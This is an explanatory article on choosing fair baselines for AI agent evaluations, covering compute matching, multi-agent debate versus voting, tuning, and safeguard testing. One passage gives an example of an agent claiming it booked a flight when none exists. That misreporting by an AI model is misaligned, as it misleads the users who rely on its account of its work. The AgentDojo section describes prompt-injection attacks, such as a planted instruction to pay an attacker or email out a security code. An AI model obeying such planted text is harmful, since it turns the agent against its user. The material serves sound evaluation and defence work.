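# Baselines for evaluating AI agent systems: budgets, sandboxes, permissions, approval steps and attacks

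## What a baseline is and which one each claim needs

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a job in many steps, such as reading files, running commands, answering customers or moving money. Laboratories and companies regularly publish new agents and new safeguards to keep agents from doing damage. They usually claim that the new system improves on another system, called the baseline, by completing more tasks or letting fewer attacks through.

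An improvement is the difference between the new system's score and the baseline's, so a low baseline score makes the improvement look larger. This can happen without dishonesty. A team may work on its own system for months and set up the comparison in an afternoon, with an older model and a fraction of the computing budget. A strong baseline is the best simple or standard alternative, run with the same resources and care as the new system. Many published gains shrink or disappear when measured against a strong baseline, though some hold up.

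### The parts of an agent system

Researchers have no strict definition of "agent". In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) consider a system more of an agent when its environment is more complex, it needs less supervision, and the language model rather than a fixed program determines what happens next.

The model only takes in text and produces text. The scaffold, which many papers call a harness, is the code and prompts that turn those outputs into actions. It sends the model its instructions, runs the tools the model requests, feeds the results back, trims the history when it grows too long and determines when the run ends. Tools are the functions the model can call, such as a file editor or a command that issues a refund. The environment is whatever the tools act on, such as a code repository, a mailbox or a shop's database. Together these make up the agent system.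 The grader is separate from it and scores what happened.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript (the full record of an attempt) from the outcome (the state of the environment afterwards). For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. The guide also notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together.

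*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well the rankings on 22 agent benchmarks would hold up with a different choice of tasks or scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. Rankings of complete model-and-scaffold systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.15 and 0.84. So if one product beats another, a buyer can be fairly confident that it ranks higher on that kind of task, but much less confident that its model is the reason. Comparisons of models in the same scaffold are also scarce. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) looked at nine benchmarks and nine prominent models, and found only two benchmarks on which earlier work had run four or more of those models in the same scaffold.

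### One task from instruction to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk. In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save.

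These instructions go to a second language model, which plays Davis. The agent never receives them and has only the shop's policy document, fifteen tools for reading and changing the order database, and whatever Davis types. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to find that she cannot have both, calculate how much each option saves, tell her, get her confirmation and file the return.

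When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single final state that the designers worked out in advance. It also searches the agent's messages for two strings, "54.04" (the price of the bottle) and "41.64" (the saving from the exchanges). Each check yields 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

An agent that files the correct return but never mentions the 41.64 gets 1 × 0 = 0, with no partial credit. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged about 61% across all 115 retail tasks.

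The grader is fast and objective, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the policy by filing the return without asking Davis to confirm, and still score 1. Anthropic describes the opposite error on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 failed a task after finding a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Using the same grader for the baseline and the new system holds both to the same rules, but it does not make the grader's errors cancel out. For example, if the baseline always asks for confirmation and the new system doesn't, the baseline gets no extra credit for following the policy.

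### Four benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks with their graders. Besides τ-bench, which also has 50 airline tasks, three others come up repeatedly in work on agents.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests software repair using 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The agent edits the code, and the grader applies the edit and runs the project's tests. A problem counts as resolved only if every relevant test passes, including at least one that failed before the original developers' fix. The best model in the paper resolved 1.96% of the problems. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), SWE-bench Verified later made the tasks more reliable, and SWE-bench Pro made them longer and harder. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to above 80% on Verified in one year. At that pace, a baseline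 score copied from a year-old paper mostly reflects the older model used to produce it.

Terminal-Bench covers work at the command line, such as compiling code or training a model. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. Each comes with an instruction, an isolated software container, a set of tests and a worked solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The benchmark also ships with a reference agent, Terminus 2, which makes a convenient baseline. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) ran it unmodified with the model GPT-5.5 as a starting point, and it solved 21 of 36 development tasks. An unmodified reference agent is easy for others to reproduce, but it may be a weak baseline because nobody has tuned it for the comparison.

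*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests security with 97 ordinary user tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and a set of attacker goals for each setting. The attacks are prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, hoping the agent will follow them. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and the file might contain an instruction to send as much money as possible to someone else. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases.

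### What would we have had otherwise?

A baseline is the alternative that a system is compared with. For someone deciding whether to adopt a new agent, that alternative is usually the same model in an ordinary scaffold, with the same money to spend.

Write *N* for the new system's score, *S* for a strong baseline's and *W* for the weak baseline's that a paper happened to use. Then

reported gain = *N* − *W* = (*N* − *S*) + (*S* − *W*)

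Suppose a new system scores 62%, a strong baseline 60% and a weak baseline 48%. A paper that compares the new system only with the weak baseline would report a gain of 14 points. Two of those points are the new system's advantage over the best simple alternative, and anyone could have gained the other 12 by using the strong baseline instead of the weak one.

The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any three scores from the same tasks and grader. It doesn't show whether *S* is strong. Evaluators have to search for better simple alternatives, and one may always turn up later, so *N* − *S* is best read as an upper bound on the advantage. If a more careful baseline reaches 63%, the two-point lead becomes a one-point deficit. The original lead may also be due to chance, which only repeated runs can settle.

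Weak baselines made progress in search-engine research look greater than it was. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements That Don't Add Up*, reviewed a decade of conference papers and found dozens of reported improvements but little evidence that document retrieval had improved overall. The baselines often scored below the median system from the original evaluation of the same test data. Lin (2018) made the same complaint about neural ranking models, and Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, checked it on 109 papers that used one test collection from 2004. In 36 of them, the baseline fell below the 2004 median. The team then added five neural models to a well-tuned conventional system, and only one, DRMM, improved it significantly. DRMM's original paper had reported a rise in average precision from 0.255 to 0.279. With the stronger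 baseline, the rise was about half as large, from 0.303 to 0.315. Lin withdrew the criticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021) because newer neural models such as BERT had produced gains that held up.

In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error, a baseline can be given too few training updates. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns a simulator of a video game and practises inside it. With the same amount of real play, it learned faster than Rainbow, an established algorithm, on nearly all the games, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. But Rainbow normally updates its network only once every four moves. In *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, Kielak (2020) estimates that SimPLe's simulated practice allowed roughly 126 times as many updates per real move. When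 Kielak gave Rainbow 32 times its usual updates, it beat SimPLe on 13 of 26 games and trained in under a day, compared with more than three weeks for SimPLe. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) reports that a lightly adjusted Rainbow matched SimPLe after 70,000 moves, scored about 25% higher after 100,000 and won 17 of the 26 games. SimPLe's developers had tuned their Rainbow baseline, but tuning alone did not make the comparison fair.

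The choice of code alone can decide the result of a comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested three public implementations of one algorithm, with the same network size, on a simulated running robot. Their average scores were 5,579, 2,845 and 850. A researcher who used the third as a baseline could have reported a large gain for another implementation of the same algorithm.

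Simple baselines have also matched elaborate systems in recent work on agents. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared elaborate systems for evolving computer programs with two very simple ways of sampling programs from a language model. Under equal budgets, at least one of the simple methods matched or beat the code-evolution system in each of the four domains tested.

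### Completing more tasks and preventing more harm

All these cases concern capability, where a single score will often do. A claim about a safeguard, meaning a measure that limits what an agent can do or what harm follows, has two halves: the safeguard prevents more harm than the alternative, and it does so at an acceptable cost in useful work. Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures that between them cover both halves:

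- Utility without attack is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

Utility under attack and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because an agent can fail at both the user's task and the attacker's. Evaluations need to measure utility because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. A low attack success rate can also come from a weak model. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection works. A test of a safeguard therefore needs a baseline that uses the same model.

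*AutoDojo* (2026) includes an example of a safeguard that reduces both attack success and utility. With no safeguard, the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro had an attack success rate below 10% on a fixed set of attacks. Adding PIGuard, a detector for injected text, lowered that rate to 0.0% but also cut utility without attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. If one task in a hundred carries an attack, then over 1,000 tasks the detector prevents less than one successful attack, while about 350 tasks that the agent would have finished go undone. An operator might still accept that if one successful attack could empty a bank account, but the 0% attack success rate alone doesn't show how much utility was lost.

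The gain identity also works for safeguards, with the signs reversed because lower is better. Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time against an unprotected agent, 12% against one with ordinary precautions and 9% against one with a new safety layer (these figures are also invented). The advertised reduction for the new layer is 31 points, but ordinary precautions account for 28 of them. The evaluator has to split the loss of utility in the same way.

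### Matching the baseline to the claim

An unprotected agent, like the one in that example, is a poor baseline whenever a competent operator would never run the agent that way. It is tempting partly because "control" has two meanings. In an experiment, the control is the comparison arm, like the patients in a drug trial who get the placebo. In computer security, and in the branch of AI safety known as AI control, a control is a protective measure. An arm with no protective measures can therefore look like the natural comparison arm. Calling the comparison arm a "baseline" and the protective measure a "safeguard" avoids this confusion.

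A competent operator's precautions depend on the job, but three are standard. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits the agent's access to files, networks and other machines. Restricted permissions give the agent only the tools and data its task needs. An approval step holds an action until a person or a rule permits it. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and one attacker goal in the same setting is to make the agent email out a security code. An agent that can only read the calendar cannot send that email even if it tries to follow the injected instructions, so a new detector that catches the injection adds no protection in that case.

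| Claim | Baseline or test it needs | What a weaker comparison credits to the new system |
|---|---|---|
| More agents help | One agent with an equal computing budget | The effect of spending more |
| The agent's autonomy helps | A fixed workflow, in which people write the steps in advance and the same model fills them in | The effect of having the model and its tools at all |
| The new safety layer helps | The same agent with a sandbox, restricted permissions and approval steps | Protection the operator would have had anyway |
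| The system resists attack | Adaptive attacks on every arm | The attacker's ignorance of the new safeguard |
| This model makes the better agent | The rival model in the same scaffold, preferably in several | The scaffold's contribution |

The fourth row concerns the attacker as well as the baseline. An attacker revises an adaptive attack in response to the safeguard under test, whereas a static attack predates the safeguard. Debenedetti and colleagues note that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack, so a static test favours a safeguard designed with that attack in mind. If attackers adapted to the new system but not to the baseline, the test would favour the baseline.

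A paper can make several of these claims at once. For example, a developer might present a team of agents, one of which reviews the others' actions, as both more capable and safer than a single agent. The capability claim needs a comparison with a single agent that has the whole team's budget, and the safety claim needs a comparison with a single agent that has ordinary safeguards. Beating one of these baselines is no evidence that the team would beat the other.

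## Matching the computing budget

A team of agents may call its language model fifteen times on a question that a single agent answers in one call. If the team scores higher, the reason may be the teamwork or the fourteen extra calls. Even a plain model scores higher when it gets several tries at each question. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators have to give the baseline a comparable budget.

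### Why more tries raise the score

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. A majority vote exploits this by sampling several independent answers from one model and keeping the most common. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and its errors on separate tries are independent. A vote over five tries is right whenever at least three of them are:

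10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

That is a gain of eight points with the same model and prompt. When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win the vote without a majority. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that if the correct answer is the model's most likely one, the accuracy of the vote approaches 100% as the number of samples grows.

Voting lowers accuracy on questions where the model favours a wrong answer. If the model is right 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a five-sample vote is right only 32% of the time. Voting also helps less when samples share mistakes, as samples from one model tend to. If the correlation between them is 0.5, averaging five samples reduces random variation only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones.

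Extra tries help more when something can check the answers. If an agent succeeds on 30% of its tries and can retry until a reliable check passes, it has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% chance of succeeding within five tries. *AI Agents That Matter* cites the extreme case of AlphaCode, a code-writing system whose accuracy rose from close to zero to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

### Retry, warming and escalation

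The same 2024 paper tested how far extra tries could go against elaborate agents. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each comes with a few example tests that an agent may run, and separate tests decide the score. The researchers reran three published agents. When its code fails, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before trying again, LDB has a model debug the program, and LATS explores alternative versions of it. The three baselines just try again:

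- Retry asks the same model up to five times, stopping when the code passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time the code fails.

| System | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 |
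| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |

Reflexion cost twice as much as a single try with GPT-4 and scored lower. LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. No complex agent was significantly more accurate than warming. In a repeat with older versions of the models, LATS scored 83.5% for $360.02, while warming scored 90.6% for $3.88. The researchers knew of no paper that proposed a new agent and compared it with any of these three baselines on HumanEval.

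An accuracy-cost curve makes such results easier to read. It plots every system by cost and accuracy, with a line through those that no other system, or mixture of systems, beats on both. Mixtures count because an operator can send some problems to one system and the rest to another. One try with GPT-4 lies below the curve, even though no single system in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. For the same $1.93, an operator could send 76% of problems to warming and 24% to escalation, and could expect to solve more of them, about 91.2%.

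HumanEval suits this approach unusually well because its problems are short and come with tests. *AI Agents That Matter* leaves open whether reflection and debugging help on harder tasks, such as SWE-bench repairs. Retrying is also awkward for agents whose actions have consequences. An agent that issues a refund must reverse it before trying again, or practise on a copy of the database.

### Which comparisons can show a gain

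Two systems rarely cost exactly the same, so evaluators need a rule for unequal budgets. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes one for comparing teams of agents with single agents. The name stands for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation. The evaluator starts by logging six resources for both systems:

- thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while reasoning, before its final answer
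- total tokens, including everything the model reads
- money
- running time
- the number of independent samples
- calls to outside tools and checkers

No two designs will match on all six, so before seeing any results, the evaluator declares which ones the comparison will hold equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then sorts baselines into four categories by what the evaluator matched. Category A is a single call to the model. Category B combines several samples without communication between them, but nobody has checked that the costs are equal. Category C gives both systems the same limit, such as a number of thinking tokens. Category D traces the baseline's accuracy-cost curve, so the evaluator can compare the team with the baseline at the same cost.

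When the team and the baseline use different amounts of resources, the conclusions an evaluator can draw depend on which used more. To credit the team with a gain, the evaluator needs a baseline that used at least as much of the declared resources and still scored lower. A baseline that used no more than the team and scored at least as well rules out a gain, because the best single-agent system with the team's full budget can only be as good or better. The comparison is inconclusive if the team beats a baseline that used less or loses to one that used more.

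The experiments in *Debate or Vote* make a good test case. Five copies of a model answered each question independently, revised their answers after reading one another's, and then voted. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and benchmark, a single run scored 0.670 and the debate 0.715, which looks like a gain of 0.045. But a majority vote over the five original answers, taken before any debate, scored 0.747. Every debate has to produce those five answers anyway, so the vote must cost less, and it rules out a gain. With differences taken before rounding:

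debate − single run = (vote − single run) + (debate − vote)

+0.045 = +0.076 − 0.031

Sampling raised the score by 7.6 points, and the debate then lowered it by 3.1. The drop was largest on arithmetic with the model Qwen2.5-7B, where the vote scored 99%, a single run 81% and the debate 76%. Debate did better than the vote in some cases, such as formal logic, where the same model scored 55.6% with debate and 54.0% with a vote. Longer debates lowered Qwen's average, from 73.8% after two rounds of revision to 70.5% after five.

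Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent has a degree of belief in every possible answer and adds weight to an answer each time a peer gives it. A round of debate then leaves an agent's belief in the correct answer unchanged on average, a property called a martingale. This result assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Debate improved when the researchers changed it to give correct answers more influence.

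### Sizing a fair vote

Five samples were enough to rule a gain out, but a debate that beat a five-sample vote would not have earned one, because debating costs more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of samples that use as many tokens as a debate:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *K* is the number of agents and *T* the number of rounds, counting the independent answers as the first round. The fraction *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample (prompt plus answer). The first term counts the model calls. The second adds the tokens in the latest answers of an agent's *K* − 1 peers, which each agent also reads from the second round on.

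For example, a debate might have five agents, two rounds, a 500-token prompt and 500-token answers, so that *r* = 0.5. Each sample uses 1,000 tokens, so the first round uses 5,000. In the second round, each agent reads the prompt and the other four agents' answers (2,500 tokens) and writes 500 more, so the round uses 15,000. The debate uses 20,000 tokens in total, as much as 20 samples, which matches the formula: 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. An evaluator who matched only the number of agents would give the vote five samples, a quarter of that budget.

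A third round raises the figure to 35. This figure applies to the two-round debates in *Debate or Vote* because the paper does not count the initial answers as a round. If agents reread the whole discussion each round instead of only the latest answers, the compute needed grows with the square of the number of rounds.

### Published gains against a stronger baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reread the results tables of nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single call and the study also reported a sampled baseline. The team failed to beat the sampled baseline in 53 of them. Only 15 of those 53 wins over a single call had clearly exceeded the statistical margin, so most could have been noise. In the other 70 comparisons, the team also beat the sampled baseline, but many of the sampled baselines used fewer resources than the team, so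 these wins don't prove a gain. Across all 516 configurations, 356 failed to beat a baseline that used no more resources than they did, 51 beat one that used at least as many, and 109 were undetermined.

Multi-agent teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than sampled or budget-matched baselines. That average is weak evidence about the field, because six of the nine studies were designed to check multi-agent claims sceptically and one of them supplied 180 of the configurations. According to a statistical model of the same data, a new study could find a modest gain for teams.

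Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a controlled experiment with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Five copies of the model debated for three rounds and scored 56.7%, using 19,571 tokens per question. A vote over 16 samples scored 58.1%, using 13,982 tokens per question. The 1.5-point gap is within the margin of error, and debate could still be up to 3.5 points better. Mixture-of-agents, in which a model reads several draft answers and combines them, scored 7.2 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens, a gap outside the margin of error. Debate also produced more false confidence, with all five agents ending up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

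The experiment included a placebo debate, in which each message came from a discussion of a different question and was cut or repeated to match the length of the real message. If agents gain from what their peers write, real messages should lead to higher scores than irrelevant ones. On MMLU-Pro, the placebo debate scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate.

The placebo mattered more in a second task, built so that sharing information could help. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four facts favouring a decoy, and each saw two of six further facts favouring the right candidate. Debate scored 18.2%, while a vote over 30 samples from agents with the same partial views scored 1.0% on almost the same number of tokens. Debate therefore beat the vote by 17 points, but it scored below both the placebo debate, at 24.8%, and guessing, which would have scored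 25%. The placebo used 48% more tokens than the real debate, so the two are not strictly comparable. A single call that saw all the facts scored 92.5%. The debating agents mostly failed to pass on what they knew, and every agent mentioned all its private facts in only 6% of cases. The vote was a poor baseline here despite its matched budget, because sampling the same misleading view 30 times mostly repeats the mistake.

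### Equal thinking tokens

The agents in these debates were small models that answered short questions. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested larger ones, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that require chaining several facts together. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. For example, a sequential team splits the question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next. Average accuracy over four models and two benchmarks was:

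| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Debate | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 38.9% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

The single agent lost by a wide margin at the 100-token limit, which is too low for useful reasoning, but led at every higher limit. Its lead over debate peaked at three points and then shrank to almost nothing. It trailed in some individual results. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder benchmark, it scored 41.9% at the 5,000-token limit, while debate scored 47.0%.

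Tran and Kiela argue that a single agent should have an advantage in principle. An agent derives its messages from information it already has, so they can't contain more about the answer than the original material did. The proof assumes that the agent reading the material uses it perfectly, which real models don't. To test how this affects the comparison, the researchers corrupted the text given to the model Qwen3-30B. The single agent was ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but a team of agents working in sequence was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

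Equal token limits did not lead to equal token use. With a 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 220 to 290 thinking tokens as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The limit also did not count the tokens agents used to read one another's messages. Because the teams used more tokens on both counts, the results where the single agent did as well are stronger evidence in its favor, and the results where a team won, including at the 100-token limit, are weaker evidence for teams.

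### Where teams of agents win

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about debate in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with many settings of each method, using up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time, and the best majority vote was right 68.7% of the time. With an estimated running time comparable to that vote's, debate reached 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. Voting stopped improving at about ten samples, so a larger vote would probably not have caught up.

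Each of these scores has a margin of error of about three points, so neither lead is reliable on its own. Picking the best setting after the fact also favours methods with more settings to vary, and voting has only one, the number of samples. Mixture-of-agents' advantage is more credible than debate's because it recurred across settings and on a second benchmark. Model size doesn't fully explain the conflict with the PACE experiment, because Wunderlich and colleagues also ran the 8B model and again found mixture-of-agents settings on the accuracy-cost curve. They didn't test reasoning models, which already generate many reasoning tokens before they answer.

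Much larger gains appear when agents can work on parts of a job in parallel. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models and the same prompts and tools. The single agent and each team had the same maximum total number of iterations, so the single agent got proportionally more steps than each team member. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63.1% and the single agent 34.9%, a relative gain of 81%. One agent could study regulatory news while others examined company filings and assessed the effect on operations.

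On a planning task in Minecraft, every type of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms. Crafting an object in the game takes a few steps in a fixed order. One team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. On SWE-bench Verified, the single agent averaged 52.2% and the teams between 44.4% and 51.1%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, using a team made almost no difference (−0.3%).

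Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), they call this threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. It is based on only six benchmarks.

The financial result is the strongest evidence for teams in any of these studies, but it was not covered by the PACE audit, which used only this study's two coding benchmarks. The gain of 28 points is far more than voting added in *Debate or Vote*. Most of it seems to have come from searching in several places at once rather than from communication. Teams whose members worked separately and had their outputs joined at the end still beat the single agent by 57%. Kim and colleagues did not test the baseline needed to check this explanation, a single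 agent that runs several times and pools its findings.

The type of task explains much of the disagreement. On a multiple-choice question every agent sees the same text, so a debate adds computation but no new information, and voting is a simple way to use the same computation. In financial research, several agents can retrieve documents that a single agent would not have reached within its limit. The studies also used different models and baselines, and each held a different resource equal.

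### Tokens, dollars, time or calls

The size of a fair baseline can change by a factor of two depending on which resource is matched. The earlier debate, with five agents, two rounds, and prompts and answers of 500 tokens each, is used again here as an example. The dollar figure below uses the GPT-4 Turbo prices in *AI Agents That Matter*, $10 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. The computing time comes from the formulas of Wunderlich and colleagues for a 70B model on eight graphics processors.

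| What the evaluator equalises | One sample | The debate | Size of the matching vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 10 | 10 samples |
| Tokens written | 500 | 5,000 | 10 samples |
| Estimated computing time | 0.095 s | 1.09 s | 11 or 12 samples |
| Money | $0.02 | $0.30 | 15 samples |
| Total tokens | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 samples |

The figures differ because debating agents read a lot, and the measures weight reading differently. A total token count weights reading and writing equally. Providers charge less for reading, and on the hardware assumed here, reading a token takes about a twelfth as long as writing one. Waiting time also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. With enough processors, 20 samples can run side by side and finish about as fast as one, but the second round of a debate can't start until the first has ended.

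Money is the right measure for a buyer, but prices change and depend on how people use the system. *AI Agents That Matter* gives an example from NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels. Giving GPT-4 a whole novel cost $99.80, about twice as much as giving it only relevant excerpts ($52.80), for almost the same accuracy. But in NovelQA the model answers all the questions about a novel at once. A reader might ask them one at a time, which would raise the cost of the whole-novel method to about $2,590. Researchers comparing the designs themselves have good reason to measure tokens or computing time instead, since these don't change with a provider's prices. Those measures can mislead buyers, though. In June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, although the two models use a similar number of parameters for each token.

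The five-sample vote in *Debate or Vote* beat debate while using no more of any of the six resources, so that result holds whichever resource the evaluator equalises. The financial teams' gain is less settled. It holds under an equal limit on iterations, but across all the benchmarks, teams with a coordinator took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and achieved about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. A buyer who pays by the token would still need to know how well a single agent performs for the same money.

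## Giving the baseline equal prompts, tools and tuning

Two systems can run the same model on the same budget and still get unequal help from their developers. A hint that took an expert a week to work out may add only a few dozen tokens to each call, so it barely affects the measured budget. The same is true of a better tool, or of settings that someone chose after fifty trial runs. A fair comparison has to match the prompts, tools and tuning as well as the budget.

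### Two simple baselines for code evolution

In code evolution, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and a surrounding system chooses which ones to build on next. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, used the method to improve several mathematical bounds. Its code is not public, so Gideoni and colleagues tested their simple baselines against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. ShinkaEvolve has tens of settings, while each baseline fits in a single Python file.

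The first baseline, random sampling, works like this:

1. Give the model the problem and ask for a program that solves it.
2. Repeat with the same prompt, up to 2,000 times, without showing the model any earlier attempt.
3. Run every program and keep the best result.

The second, sequential conditioned sampling, lets the model see some earlier work:

1. Sample 20 programs as before.
2. Write the next 20 with a longer prompt, which includes three randomly chosen programs from the previous batch and their scores. Any program that ran without crashing can be chosen.
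3. Continue for ten batches, then start again from nothing, up to six times.

Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs when choosing what to show the model, although that kind of selection is the main idea behind evolution.

The researchers compared ShinkaEvolve with two baselines, random sampling and sequential sampling, on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. One is to fit 26 circles inside a square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each method had $20 per problem, Gemini 2.5 models and the same bare problem statement. All three methods tied on two problems. On the other seven, sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four and lost on three, while random sampling won two and lost five. The baselines took one to three hours per problem and ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

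These results are good evidence that the baselines are competitive, but not that they are better. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because running all three methods cost over $70 each time. One of the baselines' wins also means little, because all three methods scored far below AlphaEvolve's earlier result. On the problem of fitting spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, both baselines reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593.

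Gideoni and colleagues tuned ShinkaEvolve more carefully than their own baselines. It was not competitive at its default settings, so they adjusted it, mainly by limiting how long the model could think so that $20 paid for more attempts. Robert Lange, the lead author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped with the runs. The baselines had sensible settings that nobody had tuned thoroughly, so any remaining imbalance in tuning probably favours ShinkaEvolve.

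Both baselines also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten hard optimisation problems, with 50 programs per method. In machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in six of ten, while random sampling beat it in only two. Almost every program crashed at first in these competitions, so the researchers added a step in which the model debugs its code. A simple baseline sometimes needs an extra component like this to be a serious competitor.

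### Hints and problem statements

ShinkaEvolve normally comes with a much richer prompt for the circle problem, which gives the best known total (2.635), suggests placing larger circles near the centre and recommends a particular optimisation library. All three runs with this prompt found the bound that ShinkaEvolve's developers had reported, compared with one of three runs with the bare problem statement. Six runs are too few to settle whether the prompt helped. If it made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded by luck, those four would include all three runs with the richer prompt one time in five. Still, researchers who gave only their own system the richer prompt could easily mistake the value of the hints for the value of the algorithm.

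Giving the baseline the same prompt as the agent system doesn't necessarily make the comparison fair. With ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt, random sampling's score on the circle-packing task fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and sequential sampling's fell from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make but the baselines don't. When they instead gave random sampling a routine that computes the largest possible radii for any set of centres, it matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples. Evaluators should therefore give both systems the same facts about the task, but present them in the way that suits each system.

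How people formulate a problem can affect results more than the prompt or the algorithm. The uncertainty inequality concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523, where lower is better, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all improved it to 0.3521. Those searches built their candidate functions from four components. With eight components, rescaled to avoid numerical errors, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The new formulation lowered the bound about twenty times as much as the original searches had. A system given the new formulation would therefore look far better than a baseline given the old one, whichever search method it used.

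### A scaffold search that lost to a majority vote

Tuning usually means trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best. The winning score is too high on average, because luck probably helped that version win. Suppose 50 scaffolds all have a true accuracy of 40%, and each measurement is typically off by 3 points. On average, the best of the 50 will score about 47% at first, but 40% when retested.

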